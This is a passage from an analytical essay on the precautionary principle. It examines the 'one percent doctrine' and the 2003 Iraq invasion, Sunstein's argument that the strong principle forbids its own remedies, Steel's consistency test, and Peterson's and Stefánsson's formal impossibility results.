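Requiring an imminent threat before using force helps prevent governments from attacking on weak evidence or when gentler measures might work. An army massing at the border is strong evidence of an attack, and when an attack is imminent, there is no time to try gentler measures. In *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, the administration argued that waiting for such strong evidence is too dangerous when weapons are hidden, because a government may see no evidence until people are dying. It therefore wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". This is a serious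 argument, since an attacker could release a virus in an airport without any visible preparation. But a government still needs to try gentler measures first if there is time. In March 2003 inspectors were still at work in Iraq, and France, Germany and Russia wanted them to continue, as the National Security Archive at George Washington University recounts. The United States and Britain stopped seeking a second resolution when it became clear that the UN Security Council would not approve one.

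John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, proposed replacing the test of imminence with a cost-benefit test. A government would consider how likely an attack was, how much damage it would do, how far a war would reduce the danger and what the war would cost. This is essentially the break-even calculation. Yoo's test would permit some wars that Webster would have forbidden, but a terrible possible outcome would not by itself justify a war. The danger is that each government would do the calculation for itself, using intelligence nobody else could check. In 2004 a UN panel advised that only the Security Council should authorise preventive wars.

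### The same argument on opposite political sides

Stern and Wiener found American and European officials using almost interchangeable language. Bush said in June 2002 that if America waited for threats to materialise fully, it would have waited too long. The same year, the European environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that someone who smells smoke does not wait until the house is burning down.

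Precaution also had different critics over Iraq than over the environment. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the UN General Assembly whether there were "new and definite findings and facts" about Iraq. Industry groups ask much the same question about chemicals. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on global warming because of the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge", and his chief regulatory official had compared the precautionary principle to a unicorn. Stern and Wiener conclude that the right tends to favour precaution against foreign enemies and oppose it for the environment, while the left does the reverse. They think both should judge each precaution by its consequences.

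Supporting Kyoto while opposing the war was not necessarily inconsistent. Runciman considers the reply that precaution meant bombing civilians in Iraq but only using energy more carefully to protect the climate. He rejects it because limits on emissions can slow economic growth in poor countries, which also causes deaths. His point is fair, but it does not show that the two policies do equal harm. Someone could accept a gradual limit on emissions and reject an invasion because the deaths from an invasion are more certain and cannot be reversed.

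The French economist Olivier Godard objects that the war does not fit the more careful versions of the precautionary principle. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 call for a scientific assessment of the risk, measures in proportion to it, a comparison of benefits and costs, and decisions that remain provisional while evidence accumulates. Overthrowing a government cannot be provisional because, unlike a ban on a food additive, it cannot be reversed when new evidence arrives. Stern and Wiener do not dispute this, but reply that the war matches the more aggressive versions, which contain no such requirements. The two claims are compatible, and together they make Iraq evidence against rules like the Seas at Risk formula and much weaker evidence against Rio's, which asks only for cost-effective measures.

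McLean and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Stern and Wiener treat the United States as the regulator and Iraq as the source of danger. But if the Security Council is the regulator, the United States looks like a company with a hazardous new product, preventive war. It would then have to persuade the Council that the product is safe, and the precautionary principle would count against the invasion. Domestic law usually settles who the regulator is, but in March 2003 the governments on the Security Council disagreed about this.

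### What investigators found

After the invasion, the Bush administration sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,500 people, to look for weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in October 2004 that Iraq had given up its weapons in 1991 and had no active chemical, biological or nuclear programmes when the war began, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). Helfont (2023) notes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that no one found active ties between Iraq and Osama bin Laden either.

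Duelfer also found that Saddam's ability to develop such weapons had shrunk during twelve years of sanctions, as the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says*. Bush's main argument against waiting had been that Saddam was growing stronger. The threat did have some basis, because sanctions had been eroding before September 11 and the Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once they ended.

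Stern and Wiener summarise the first official inquiries. The US Senate's intelligence committee examined the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, and found that most of its key judgements were overstated or lacked support. The agencies had no sources of their own in Iraq reporting on the weapons after 1998. They had also assumed that Iraq had weapons programmes and told their collectors to uncover them rather than to find out whether they existed. A presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in 2005 and judged Bush's daily briefings even more alarmist than the estimate.

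In Britain, Lord Butler's committee found that the government had dropped caveats from its September 2002 dossier on Iraq. The government warned in the dossier that Iraqi forces could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, but drafters had removed the qualification that the original intelligence concerned battlefield weapons.

The Senate committee found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to exaggerate. But the analysts had their own reasons to lean towards alarm. They had recently failed to foresee the September 11 attacks, and the political scientist Peter Feaver lists eleven occasions, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, on which a weapons programme proved more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, adds that analysts have a self-interested reason to predict disaster, because they are treated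 as heroes if it happens and people are too relieved to complain if it doesn't.

As a result, precaution may have entered the decision twice, first in the intelligence estimates and then in the president's response to them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a country has weapons, but reports 90 percent to be on the safe side. The president then treats 90 percent as certainty for the same reason. Each has added what seems a reasonable margin, but the president does not know that the analyst has already added one. The toxicologists' safety factor of 100 avoids this problem because everyone can see it and adjust it.

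### Counting the risks

Stern and Wiener judge a precaution by weighing the reduction in the target risk, plus any side benefits, against the direct costs and the countervailing risks. The target risk here is an attack with weapons of mass destruction. They illustrate it with an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people, an expected loss of 5,000 lives a year.

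Several economists had tried to forecast the rest. William Nordhaus put the cost of the war over a decade at 99 billion dollars if it was short and went well, and about 1.9 trillion if it dragged on. Those figures included effects on oil prices and the wider economy but no value for lives lost. Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, in a paper dated March 2003, compared invasion with continued containment of Saddam and found a large net benefit from invasion, mainly because they expected his removal to save at least 200,000 Iraqi lives over about thirty years. They assumed that he would otherwise go on killing at his past rate. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec returned to the question in 2005 with actual figures.

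| | Forecast | Situation by 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the war | Six days to six months (Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, February 2003) | Insurgency might last up to 12 years (Rumsfeld, June 2005) |
| US spending | Apparently under 100 billion dollars (Bush administration) | More than 150 billion dollars |
| Deaths | About 35,000 over some thirty years (Davis and colleagues) | About 32,000 in under three years (Wallsten and Kosec) |
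| Oil price | 25 to 65 dollars a barrel in 2004 (Nordhaus) | About 60 dollars in June 2005 |

Wallsten and Kosec estimated that the war had cost 428 billion dollars up to 2005 and had avoided costs of 116 billion. Both totals include lives, valued at 6.5 million dollars for an American and 3.5 million for an Iraqi. Valuing Iraqi lives equally would not have reversed the result, because about 30,000 Iraqis had died, more than the 24,000 whom the end of Saddam's rule was assumed to have saved.

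The number of deaths was in dispute. By October 2005 the website Iraq Body Count had recorded between 26,568 and 29,922 civilian deaths, but a household survey published in *The Lancet* a year earlier had suggested about 100,000 deaths. These figures all come from the early years of the war. Later estimates put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands and the cost to the United States alone at well over a trillion dollars.

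None of the economists included the risk that the war would lead to more terrorism, which Stern and Wiener consider one of the most important. They argue that the occupation may have humiliated Muslims and so helped al-Qaeda recruit, and that it tied down American forces while Iran and North Korea were much closer to deploying such weapons than Iraq had been. It also divided NATO. Because the alarm over Iraq was false, other countries may not believe the next one, even if it is true.

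A rough calculation shows that these risks could change whether the war was justified, even if Saddam had the weapons. Davis and colleagues forecast that the war would lead to 35,000 deaths. Leaving aside any lives saved by ending Saddam's rule, an invasion that removed all of Stern and Wiener's illustrative threat would save an expected 5,000 lives a year, so the lives saved would equal the deaths after seven years. If the invasion also made an equally deadly attack by someone else half a percentage point more likely each year, it would save a net 2,500 lives a year, and this would take fourteen years. If it raised that risk by a full percentage point, the lives saved would never equal the deaths. Nobody knew which of these cases was closest to the truth.

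On these figures, the economic case for the war also relied heavily on the Iraqi lives it was supposed to save. Davis and colleagues did not include the benefit of seizing Iraq's weapons. Yet Blair said at Sedgefield that regime change alone "could not be and was not our justification for war".

### Did the one percent doctrine cause the war?

When Cheney made his remark in November 2001, he was talking about al-Qaeda and Pakistani scientists, not Iraq. Suskind's claim that the doctrine led to the war therefore depends on showing that officials applied the same reasoning to Iraq. The speeches give him some support, but a large problem is that officials who believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons did not need a special rule for unlikely threats. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 expressed high confidence that Iraq had these weapons, and Tenet told Bush that the case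 was a "slam dunk". The White House's *Global Message* (2002), issued the day after the Cincinnati speech, stated as fact that Saddam had them.

Still, the existence of the weapons was only one step in the argument. For the weapons to kill Americans, Saddam also had to use them or give them to terrorists, and the attack had to succeed. Bush presented the weapons as a fact, but he said only that Iraq "could decide on any given day" to arm a terrorist. If the weapons were 90 percent likely to exist and, given that they existed, 2 percent likely to lead to a successful attack, the probability of such an attack would be 1.8 percent. So officials may have felt sure about the weapons and applied something like Cheney's rule to the risk that they would be used.

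Historians and political scientists have other explanations. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023), a review of twenty years of scholarship, divides them into a hegemony school and a security school, which holds that Bush invaded mainly to protect the United States from the combination of Iraqi weapons and terrorism. The historian Melvyn Leffler emphasises fear of another attack, along with American power and hubris. Scholars on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argue that the main aim was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have shifted the balance of power in Iraq's favour. That is an ordinary motive for preventive war and does not require a one percent threshold.

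Members of the hegemony school think that the Bush administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. On one version of this view, September 11 had challenged American authority, and defeating a defiant enemy would make other states afraid to challenge it. If so, the probability that Saddam had weapons mattered mainly for winning support for the war. Robert Jervis, a political scientist whom Stern and Wiener quote, thought that the danger from Iraq was too remote to justify the effort even on the inflated estimates, and that the war made sense only as part of a project to transform the Middle East. Stern and Wiener reply that the public rationale was precautionary whatever the private motive, but this doesn't show that precaution caused the war.

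The choice of target is probably the best evidence against Suskind's claim. A government that applied the one percent doctrine consistently would have had at least as much reason to attack North Korea, or to invade Pakistan, whose scientists had prompted the remark. Runciman reports that Blair, when asked why he had chosen Saddam, answered privately, "Because we can." This suggests that leaders did weigh the drawbacks of different wars, which the doctrine rules out. Worst-case thinking after September 11 probably made the invasion easier to support and defend, but there is little evidence that a one percent rule decided it.

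### A bad outcome or a bad decision

A fair judgement of the decision to invade has to consider what leaders knew in March 2003, or could easily have found out. The absence of weapons does not by itself show that the decision was wrong, just as a flood wall is not a mistake merely because no flood comes. Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability of Iraqi weapons might have justified a war that leaders expected to be cheap and safe, given the damage such weapons could do. An internal CIA review also found the intelligence agencies' assessment reasonable given the information they had.

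By March, the inspections had given officials new evidence about Iraq's weapons. Suppose officials had been 90 percent sure in November that the weapons existed, and thought a search lasting until March had a 70 percent chance of finding them if they did. When the inspectors found nothing, the officials should have lowered their estimate to about 73 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance of success, they should have lowered it to about 47 percent. PBS reported that Duelfer, who had expected to find more weapons than he did, told senators that Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors was a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles.

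Blair replied that delay would have been risky. If America and its allies had backed down in public, he argued, Saddam would have strung the inspectors along and returned to his plans. He had a point, since Saddam readmitted them only when a large force was gathering around him. That was a reason to keep up the threat of force, but it does not show that invading in March was better than several more months of inspections with the troops still nearby. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who supported the war, described the choice as war now or a much worse war later, which left out the option of continuing inspections under threat of force.

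Leaders could also have examined the consequences more carefully. Stern and Wiener found no systematic comparison of benefits, costs and risks made before the invasion, although the administration had promised in its strategy to weigh them. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a review quoted on Duck of Minerva, wrote that most other presidents would have asked questions and might have called a meeting of the National Security Council to weigh the options. Runciman thinks Blair could have made a respectable case based on comparative risk, arguing that war with Iraq was less dangerous than war with North Korea or Pakistan, and less dangerous in 2003 than it might be in 2013. But Blair would also have had to show that he had taken the risks of the aftermath seriously, and Runciman saw too little evidence of planning for them.

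The most damaging omission was the risk that invading Iraq would spread its weapons. The build-up to the invasion took months, which would have given Saddam time to hide the weapons or pass them on, and the fighting could have let terrorists steal what remained. After the invasion, Iraqi authorities reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that the International Atomic Energy Agency had sealed and specifically warned the United States to guard. Stern and Wiener point out that the danger of spreading weapons to terrorists would have been greatest if Iraq had possessed them. The invasion might therefore have caused the attack it was meant to prevent, and the more confident officials were that the weapons existed, the more seriously they should have taken that risk.

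## The argument that the strong principle forbids what it requires

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". He thinks strict precautions create dangers of their own so often that a consistent rule against serious risks would forbid the precautions too. The invasion of Iraq, for example, could have given terrorists the weapons that Bush wanted to keep from them. Critics more often complain that the principle would waste money on remote dangers and leave everyone poorer. Sunstein finds this partly right but incomplete, because a cautious society would also take precautions against becoming poor.

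### The argument step by step

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a scientifically plausible risk of serious harm, unless someone shows that the step is safe.
2. Every available option creates such a risk, including strict regulation, mild regulation and doing nothing.
3. Therefore the strong principle forbids every available option.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Leaving an activity alone is one of the options the principle forbids, so a government violates the principle whatever it does.

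Premise 1 goes beyond the wording of most precautionary texts, which restrict "activities" such as dumping waste or selling a chemical. Sunstein applies the same standard to the regulator's own decision. Regulations can kill people, as chemicals can, and there is no obvious reason for a rule meant to prevent deaths to exclude those caused by regulation.

In support of premise 2, Sunstein points out that a regulator who takes years to approve medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Expensive regulation may also do harm by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to have worse health. One estimate is that society loses a life for every $7.25 million that regulation costs, and another study puts the figure at $15 million. Researchers dispute both the numbers and the causal link, and Sunstein endorses neither figure. He only needs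 the link to be plausible, because the strong principle requires no more evidence than that to forbid something, which makes it easy for critics to turn the principle against its own remedies.

Governments sometimes face this choice with many lives at stake. In 2002 Zambia refused thousands of tons of American maize because it probably contained genetically modified kernels. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms*, quotes Sunstein's account, in which the World Health Organization predicted that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more maize. To guard against the uncertain danger of modified maize, Zambia's officials accepted a risk of starvation that was probably much larger.

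### Arsenic in drinking water

Arsenic occurs naturally in some American drinking water. President Clinton's administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, and the question became one of the most controversial environmental issues of President Bush's first year. According to Sunstein, the lower limit would cost over 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as 5 lives a year or as many as 112. If regulatory spending causes deaths at the rates mentioned above, 200 million dollars of it would cause about 13 deaths on one estimate and 28 on the other.

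| Deaths caused by the cost of the lower limit | Net lives saved a year, low estimate of benefits | Net lives saved a year, high estimate of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 112 |
| 13 (one per 15 million dollars) | −8 | 99 |
| 28 (one per 7.25 million dollars) | −23 | 84 |

The strong principle requires the lower limit because the old one might be killing more than a hundred people a year, but it also forbids the lower limit because paying for it might kill 28.

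Yet an official who compared these figures would not be paralysed. Even if the cost causes 28 deaths, the lower limit saves lives on balance as long as the high estimate of its benefits has more than about a one in five chance of being right. The deadlock arises because the strong principle rules out any option that carries a serious risk, without comparing the sizes of the risks.

Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, raised another danger. In parts of the West and Midwest, she said, the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close, and their customers had dug wells with even worse water. She mentioned natural arsenic levels of 700 parts per billion and more. If harm rises in proportion to the dose, as the agency assumes by default, a household that switched from tap water at 50 parts per billion to a well at 700 would lose as much as 16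 households would gain if their water improved from 50 to 10.

Even the agency's default assumption, that every dose does harm, may not be the cautious one. Some evidence suggests that many substances that are toxic in large doses are beneficial in very small ones. If so, a regulator could cause illness by removing the last traces of such a substance.

### Nuclear power

Building nuclear reactors and banning them both carry environmental dangers. A reactor accident could be catastrophic, and no operator can prove that one will never happen, so the strong principle forbids reactors. But a country that bans them may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet. China has relied on nuclear energy partly to reduce both problems. The strong principle also forbids coal plants, and if the country builds neither, high energy prices create health risks too.

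Even the response to an accident can do harm. After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout. Sunstein cites the radiation researcher Maurice Tubiana, who argued that officials should have compared the harm they might prevent with the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation might cause.

In 2003 Sunstein considered solar and other renewable power as a way out, but replied that it had problems of feasibility and expense. Solar and wind power have since become far cheaper. If a country can replace its reactors with them quickly enough, it may have an option without any comparable danger, which would make premise 2 false for that country. Sunstein says that "as a logical matter" no society can be highly precautionary about every risk, but whether a particular choice includes a safe option is a question of fact. A safe option is less likely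 to exist when time is short. A country that shuts its reactors before the replacements are ready has to burn other fuels in the meantime or go without the electricity.

### Why the strong principle still seems to guide people

If the strong principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people use it to reach definite conclusions. Sunstein argues that they can do so because they see only some of the risks, and he describes five habits of mind that determine which ones they see.

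Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In experiments, people who received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who had not received one. People see a dangerous new chemical as a loss, but a useful medicine that never reaches the market as only a missed gain. They also tolerate familiar dangers, such as driving, more readily than new ones of the same size.

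Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. The public generally thinks natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but 85 percent of the toxicologists in one survey disagreed. According to figures Sunstein cites, ionising radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths in England each year, and human sources account for only 25 of them.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made many Americans afraid of nuclear power. Sunstein thinks France, which depended heavily on nuclear power, had no strong movement to ban it partly because no such accident had happened there.

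Probability neglect has the closest connection to worst-case rules. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a 20-dollar penalty or of a short, painful electric shock. The median offer to avoid the penalty rose from 1 dollar at a 1 percent chance to 18 dollars at a 99 percent chance, while the median offer to avoid the shock rose only from 7 dollars to 10. People responded to a 1 percent chance of a shock almost as strongly as to near certainty, which is roughly how governments would respond to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe under the one percent doctrine.

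Finally, people often overlook how a change in one part of a system affects the rest. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to improve life in a computer-simulated region, and many of them, including highly educated professionals, caused disasters. Some added cattle without foreseeing that the herds would overgraze the land. In New York in 1993, parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, though a child's risk of getting cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents turned against the work once it had kept schools closed for weeks. In a 1998 poll, 59 percent of Americans supported the Kyoto treaty on global warming, but only 11 percent would have supported it if it cost the average household 100 dollars a month.

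These findings make the explanation plausible, but the experiments did not test people applying the precautionary principle. Someone may also fear one risk and accept another for good reasons. Sunstein thinks people who want strict controls on greenhouse gases often neglect probability, but he also thinks the facts seem to justify such controls.

### The one percent doctrine applied to itself

Cheney's rule has the same weakness. If there was a 1 percent chance that Saddam would arm terrorists, officials had to treat it as a certainty, but an invasion could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose Iraq was 90 percent likely to have chemical or biological weapons and, if it had them, there was a 1.2 percent chance that terrorists would steal some during the fighting and use them in a devastating attack. The chance that an invasion would cause such an attack was then about 1.1 percent, so the doctrine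 also required officials to treat that as a certainty. The right response would then probably have been to stay out of Iraq.

Officials who apply the doctrine to one threat at a time must therefore both invade and not invade. They could avoid the contradiction by treating both catastrophes as certain and choosing the smaller, but this can lead to a very bad decision. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile state will kill 500,000 people, and a 50 percent chance that invading it will start a regional war that kills 400,000. An official who treats both as certain will invade, because 400,000 deaths are fewer than 500,000. Yet the expected loss from invading is 200,000 lives, forty times the expected loss of 5,000 from not invading.

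The same difficulty arises with less violent responses. A cargo ship might smuggle in a nuclear weapon, so a strict one percent doctrine seems to require the United States to close its borders. But closing them might itself cause thousands of deaths by increasing global poverty, according to a City Journal review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios*.

Officials can follow the doctrine without noticing this problem if they apply it only to some catastrophes. The Bush administration did not apply it to climate change, as Petzold pointed out, and does not seem to have applied it to catastrophes its own wars might cause.

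The philosopher Neil Manson made a more general version of this point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He considered a rule that requires a remedy whenever an activity might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. But the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. Drastic cuts in emissions, for example, could conceivably cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war.

Manson's objection resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that believing in God is worthwhile even if God probably does not exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics answered that there might instead be a god who punishes people for that belief. Both objections reason that if a bare possibility is enough to justify an action, another is enough to forbid it.

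### Thresholds and wider frames

In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) defend the principle against the charge that it would prohibit almost everything. Sweden's fishermen, for instance, had feared it would end all fishing. Sandin and colleagues reply that they could find no authoritative version that requires action without any evidence of a hazard. They also recommend a de minimis threshold, so that a regulator could ignore a risk clearly below it without knowing the risk's exact size. Their example is an imaginary food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, that has a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of giving someone cancer over a lifetime. If all eight billion people on Earth ate it, the expected number of cancers would be less than a billionth of one case.

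A threshold is a good answer to Manson's objection, because it would exclude most stories about emissions cuts that lead to nuclear war, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's. The philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the principle is still incoherent whenever the precaution's own risks are above the threshold. That can easily happen with nuclear power, where both reactors and coal plants pose substantial risks.

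Sandin and colleagues have a different reply to the charge that precautions create new risks. They blame the narrow way people frame the decision. An official who considers only the environmental damage from pesticides may ban them and cause a famine. The official would make the same mistake by maximising expected benefit within that narrow frame, so they see no special problem with precaution. They propose widening the frame and applying the precautionary principle to precautionary measures as well.

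This reply explains some bad decisions, but it doesn't rescue the strong principle. Once the official considers both the pesticides and the famine, a rule that compares expected losses gives an answer. The strong principle forbids both options, so the wider frame reveals its conflict. Steel notes that Sunstein's objection is most naturally read as saying that the principle gives conflicting advice within a single frame. Sandin and colleagues also accept the extension that Sunstein makes in premise 1, since they ask people to apply the principle to its own remedies. They can avoid his conclusion only by letting people adjust how much evidence the principle requires and how strict its remedy is.

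Sandin later suggested that a precaution is always a precaution against a particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel finds no justification for leaving a plausible and significant harm out of the decision. If resistant bacteria might kill other patients, doctors should consider that risk when deciding how often to prescribe antibiotics.

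Another defence is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so harm from a chemical matters more than the benefits people lose under a ban. Steel replies that a government acts when it imposes a ban. The duty not to cause harm therefore counts against regulations that hurt people, and only a weaker duty to help counts in favour of protecting the public. The defence would make regulation harder to justify, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

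### Steel's consistency test

Steel thinks the answer is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

Steel gives the example of a version that bans any activity that might cause irreversible harm. If people use it to ban nuclear power, it also forbids the ban, because the ban might lead people to burn more coal and cause irreversible warming. Another of his examples requires switching to an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm. Someone who used this version against reactors could not consistently recommend coal instead, since there is strong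 evidence that coal causes such harm. But they might be able to recommend wind power, if it is feasible and there is no similar evidence against it.

The test also applies to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Steel says that the principle could not justify the invasion if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it. An official would have to find a version that applied to the threat from Saddam but not to the dangers of the war. That would have been hard, because there was better evidence that wars kill many people than that Saddam would arm terrorists.

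Requiring consistency removes the contradiction but makes the principle less distinctive. If both the activity and the precaution are dangerous, officials have to raise the required level of evidence or severity until only one of them meets it, which in effect means comparing the two risks. Sunstein had already said that an amended principle would increasingly resemble an attempt to weigh the health benefits of regulation against its harms to health. Steel's version still keeps the central demand of the Rio Declaration, because it prohibits officials from using uncertainty about the comparison as an excuse for continual delay.

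A precaution can also pass the test while doing little good. This can happen when the original threat only just meets the rule's conditions and the precaution's own risks fall just short of them. Officials can use efficiency to choose between consistent precautions, but not to decide whether the best one is worth taking.

### Whether cost-benefit analysis does better

Sunstein's account of cognitive bias creates a problem for his argument that the strong principle is paralysing. If biased people overlook some of the risks, they will not notice that the principle forbids every option, so it will not paralyse them. Steve Clarke makes this point about Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle* (2010). He adds that pervasive bias would also distort cost-benefit analysis, because an analyst who overlooks a risk cannot include it. To show that officials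 should prefer cost-benefit analysis, Sunstein would have to show that biased people make better decisions with it than with the precautionary principle, and Clarke finds that the book does not show this.

Clarke rejects four quick ways to repair the argument. He thinks a slower argument could succeed if it used evidence about how far people can reduce their biases. The New York asbestos case offers some support, because parents judged the work differently once they could see its drawbacks. Requiring officials to list drawbacks might have the same effect on them. However, the parents noticed the drawbacks because the schools had already closed, so the case doesn't show that analysts would have predicted them.

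Clarke's objection also doesn't make the strong principle coherent. If people can follow a rule only by overlooking half of what it implies, their biases determine what they decide. With different biases, they could use the same rule to support the opposite policy.

### Going to war and waiting

Even if every option carries some risk, people may understand some options better than others. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004), the economist John Quiggin argues that formal estimates of a project's outcome always leave something out. Surprises are usually unpleasant, so incomplete estimates tend to be too optimistic, and the less people understand the problem, the larger the error.

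Quiggin applies this to preventive war. If a country waits a few months, the threat will either grow or fade, and the main risk is that the country may have to fight later on worse terms. The consequences of starting a war are much harder to predict. Quiggin therefore thinks governments should avoid or postpone a war even when a simple calculation slightly favours it. The reasons for invading Iraq in March 2003 included the difficulty of fighting in summer and the burden of keeping troops on standby in Kuwait, which he calls "absurdly trivial in retrospect".

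One reader, Will Ambrosini, objected that Bush saw the status quo as the uncertain option, because nobody knew whether Saddam's weapons would reach terrorists. He also asked why only bad things should be hard to foresee. A partial answer is that governments usually choose the plans that look best, and some plans look good only because the planners have missed a problem. This makes disappointment more common than pleasant surprise. But officials may also choose to wait because they have missed a danger, so the argument is strongest when the delay is short and they can watch the threat in the meantime.

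Another reader added that a government can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to go to war. The strong principle can't account for this difference if it forbids both options outright. A rule that compared the two options could give extra weight to the reversible one.

Quiggin's argument can support government action as well as inaction. If greenhouse gases rise to levels that people have never experienced, the consequences may be harder to predict than those of cutting emissions. His reasoning would then support strict controls.

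### Which versions the argument defeats

Critics who call the precautionary principle "incoherent" can mean several things. Ahteensuu finds that its usual definitions do not contradict themselves, and argues that people who apply it inconsistently could do the same with any other rule. Formal studies such as *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) test whether the principle is consistent with other requirements of rational choice. Sunstein argues that it gives conflicting instructions, but whether it does depends on how broadly people apply it.

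The Seas at Risk formula, under which a small amount of doubt is enough to stop an activity, can be read in two ways. If it applies to every decision, including the government's, it often forbids both an activity and the order to stop it. If it applies only to companies and other private actors, a government can obey it without contradiction by stopping everything doubtful, but its supporters then have to explain why deaths caused by stopping an activity should not count.

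In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) proposes a licensing system that would require chemical manufacturers to show that their products pose no significant risk to health or the environment. Officials can follow this rule by refusing a licence until the manufacturer provides the evidence. The system may still keep useful products off the market for too long, as slow drug approval does, but that harm would not make the policy incoherent.

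The Rio version easily withstands this argument because it calls only for cost-effective measures. Ahteensuu suggests that the costs could include harm to health as well as money. The Wingspread Statement also withstands it if officials properly examine all the alternatives, as the statement requires. Sunstein himself accepts worst-case reasoning in a few situations where nobody can estimate the probabilities.

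The one percent doctrine fails when it requires an attack, because a war can easily have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe of its own, and the doctrine would then also forbid the attack. It did not forbid Tenet's trip to Islamabad, which was very unlikely to cause a disaster.

Even where Sunstein's argument succeeds, it does not show that any particular ban is wrong. Opponents of nuclear power can still argue that reactors are more dangerous than whatever would replace them, but they have to compare the risks rather than rely on the strong principle.

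## Proofs that precaution conflicts with consistent choice

Sunstein's argument depends on facts about the world, because a single safe option would defeat it. Several philosophers have looked for a proof that precaution cannot be a sound rule for choosing between actions, whatever the facts. The best-known attempt is Martin Peterson's 2006 paper "The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent". Four years earlier, Peterson and Sandin had defended the principle against other charges.

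Peterson showed that nobody can follow the principle while also meeting several other conditions that he considers reasonable requirements of good decision-making. The title of his paper overstates this result. As Boyer-Kassem points out, Peterson did not show that the principle contradicts itself, or that it gives contradictory instructions when officials apply it to different risks. His proof shows that either the principle or at least one of the other conditions has to be given up, but not which. A critic will give up the principle, but a defender can give up another condition instead if that is a small enough sacrifice.

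### Peterson's four conditions

In Peterson's framework, a decision-maker chooses between acts without knowing the actual state of the world, and each act's outcome depends on that state. A government that permits a pesticide, for example, might get better crops, unchanged crops, or better crops and a thousand deaths a year. Peterson calls an outcome like the last one "fatal", meaning only that it is bad enough for precaution to apply. The decision-maker has no numerical probabilities, but can judge that one outcome is more likely than another.

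Peterson's second theorem, the more powerful of two, concerns four conditions:

- Minimal precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Archimedes: if an ordinary outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
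- Total order: a decision-maker can rank any two acts, never prefers each of them to the other, and prefers A to C whenever he prefers A to B and B to C. The last requirement is called transitivity.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every state of the world, do not prefer the other.

Peterson proved that no set of preferences meets all four conditions. He thought the first so weak that any supporter of precaution would have to accept it. The other three also looked reasonable, so he concluded that the principle was at fault.

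Archimedes is the least familiar of the four. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble, adapted from Steel, that has four equally likely results: +10, +5, −5 and −10, where −10 is the fatal one. Suppose the chance of +10 falls from 25 to 15 percent and the chance of +5 rises from 25 to 35. If the chance of −10 also falls to 15 percent and the chance of −5 rises to 35, the gamble is as good as before, because its average result is still zero. In reverse, the same changes mean accepting a higher chance of catastrophe in return for better ordinary prospects, which is where the conflict with precaution starts.

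### Small steps that add up

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson proves a stronger theorem in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) that makes the conflict easier to see. He drops dominance and weakens Archimedes, assuming only that better ordinary prospects can make up for some non-negligible rise in the likelihood of a catastrophe. He argues that most people already accept such trades. They support research on artificial intelligence because it could bring safer roads and better medical diagnosis, even though many scholars have warned that it could lead to a catastrophe.

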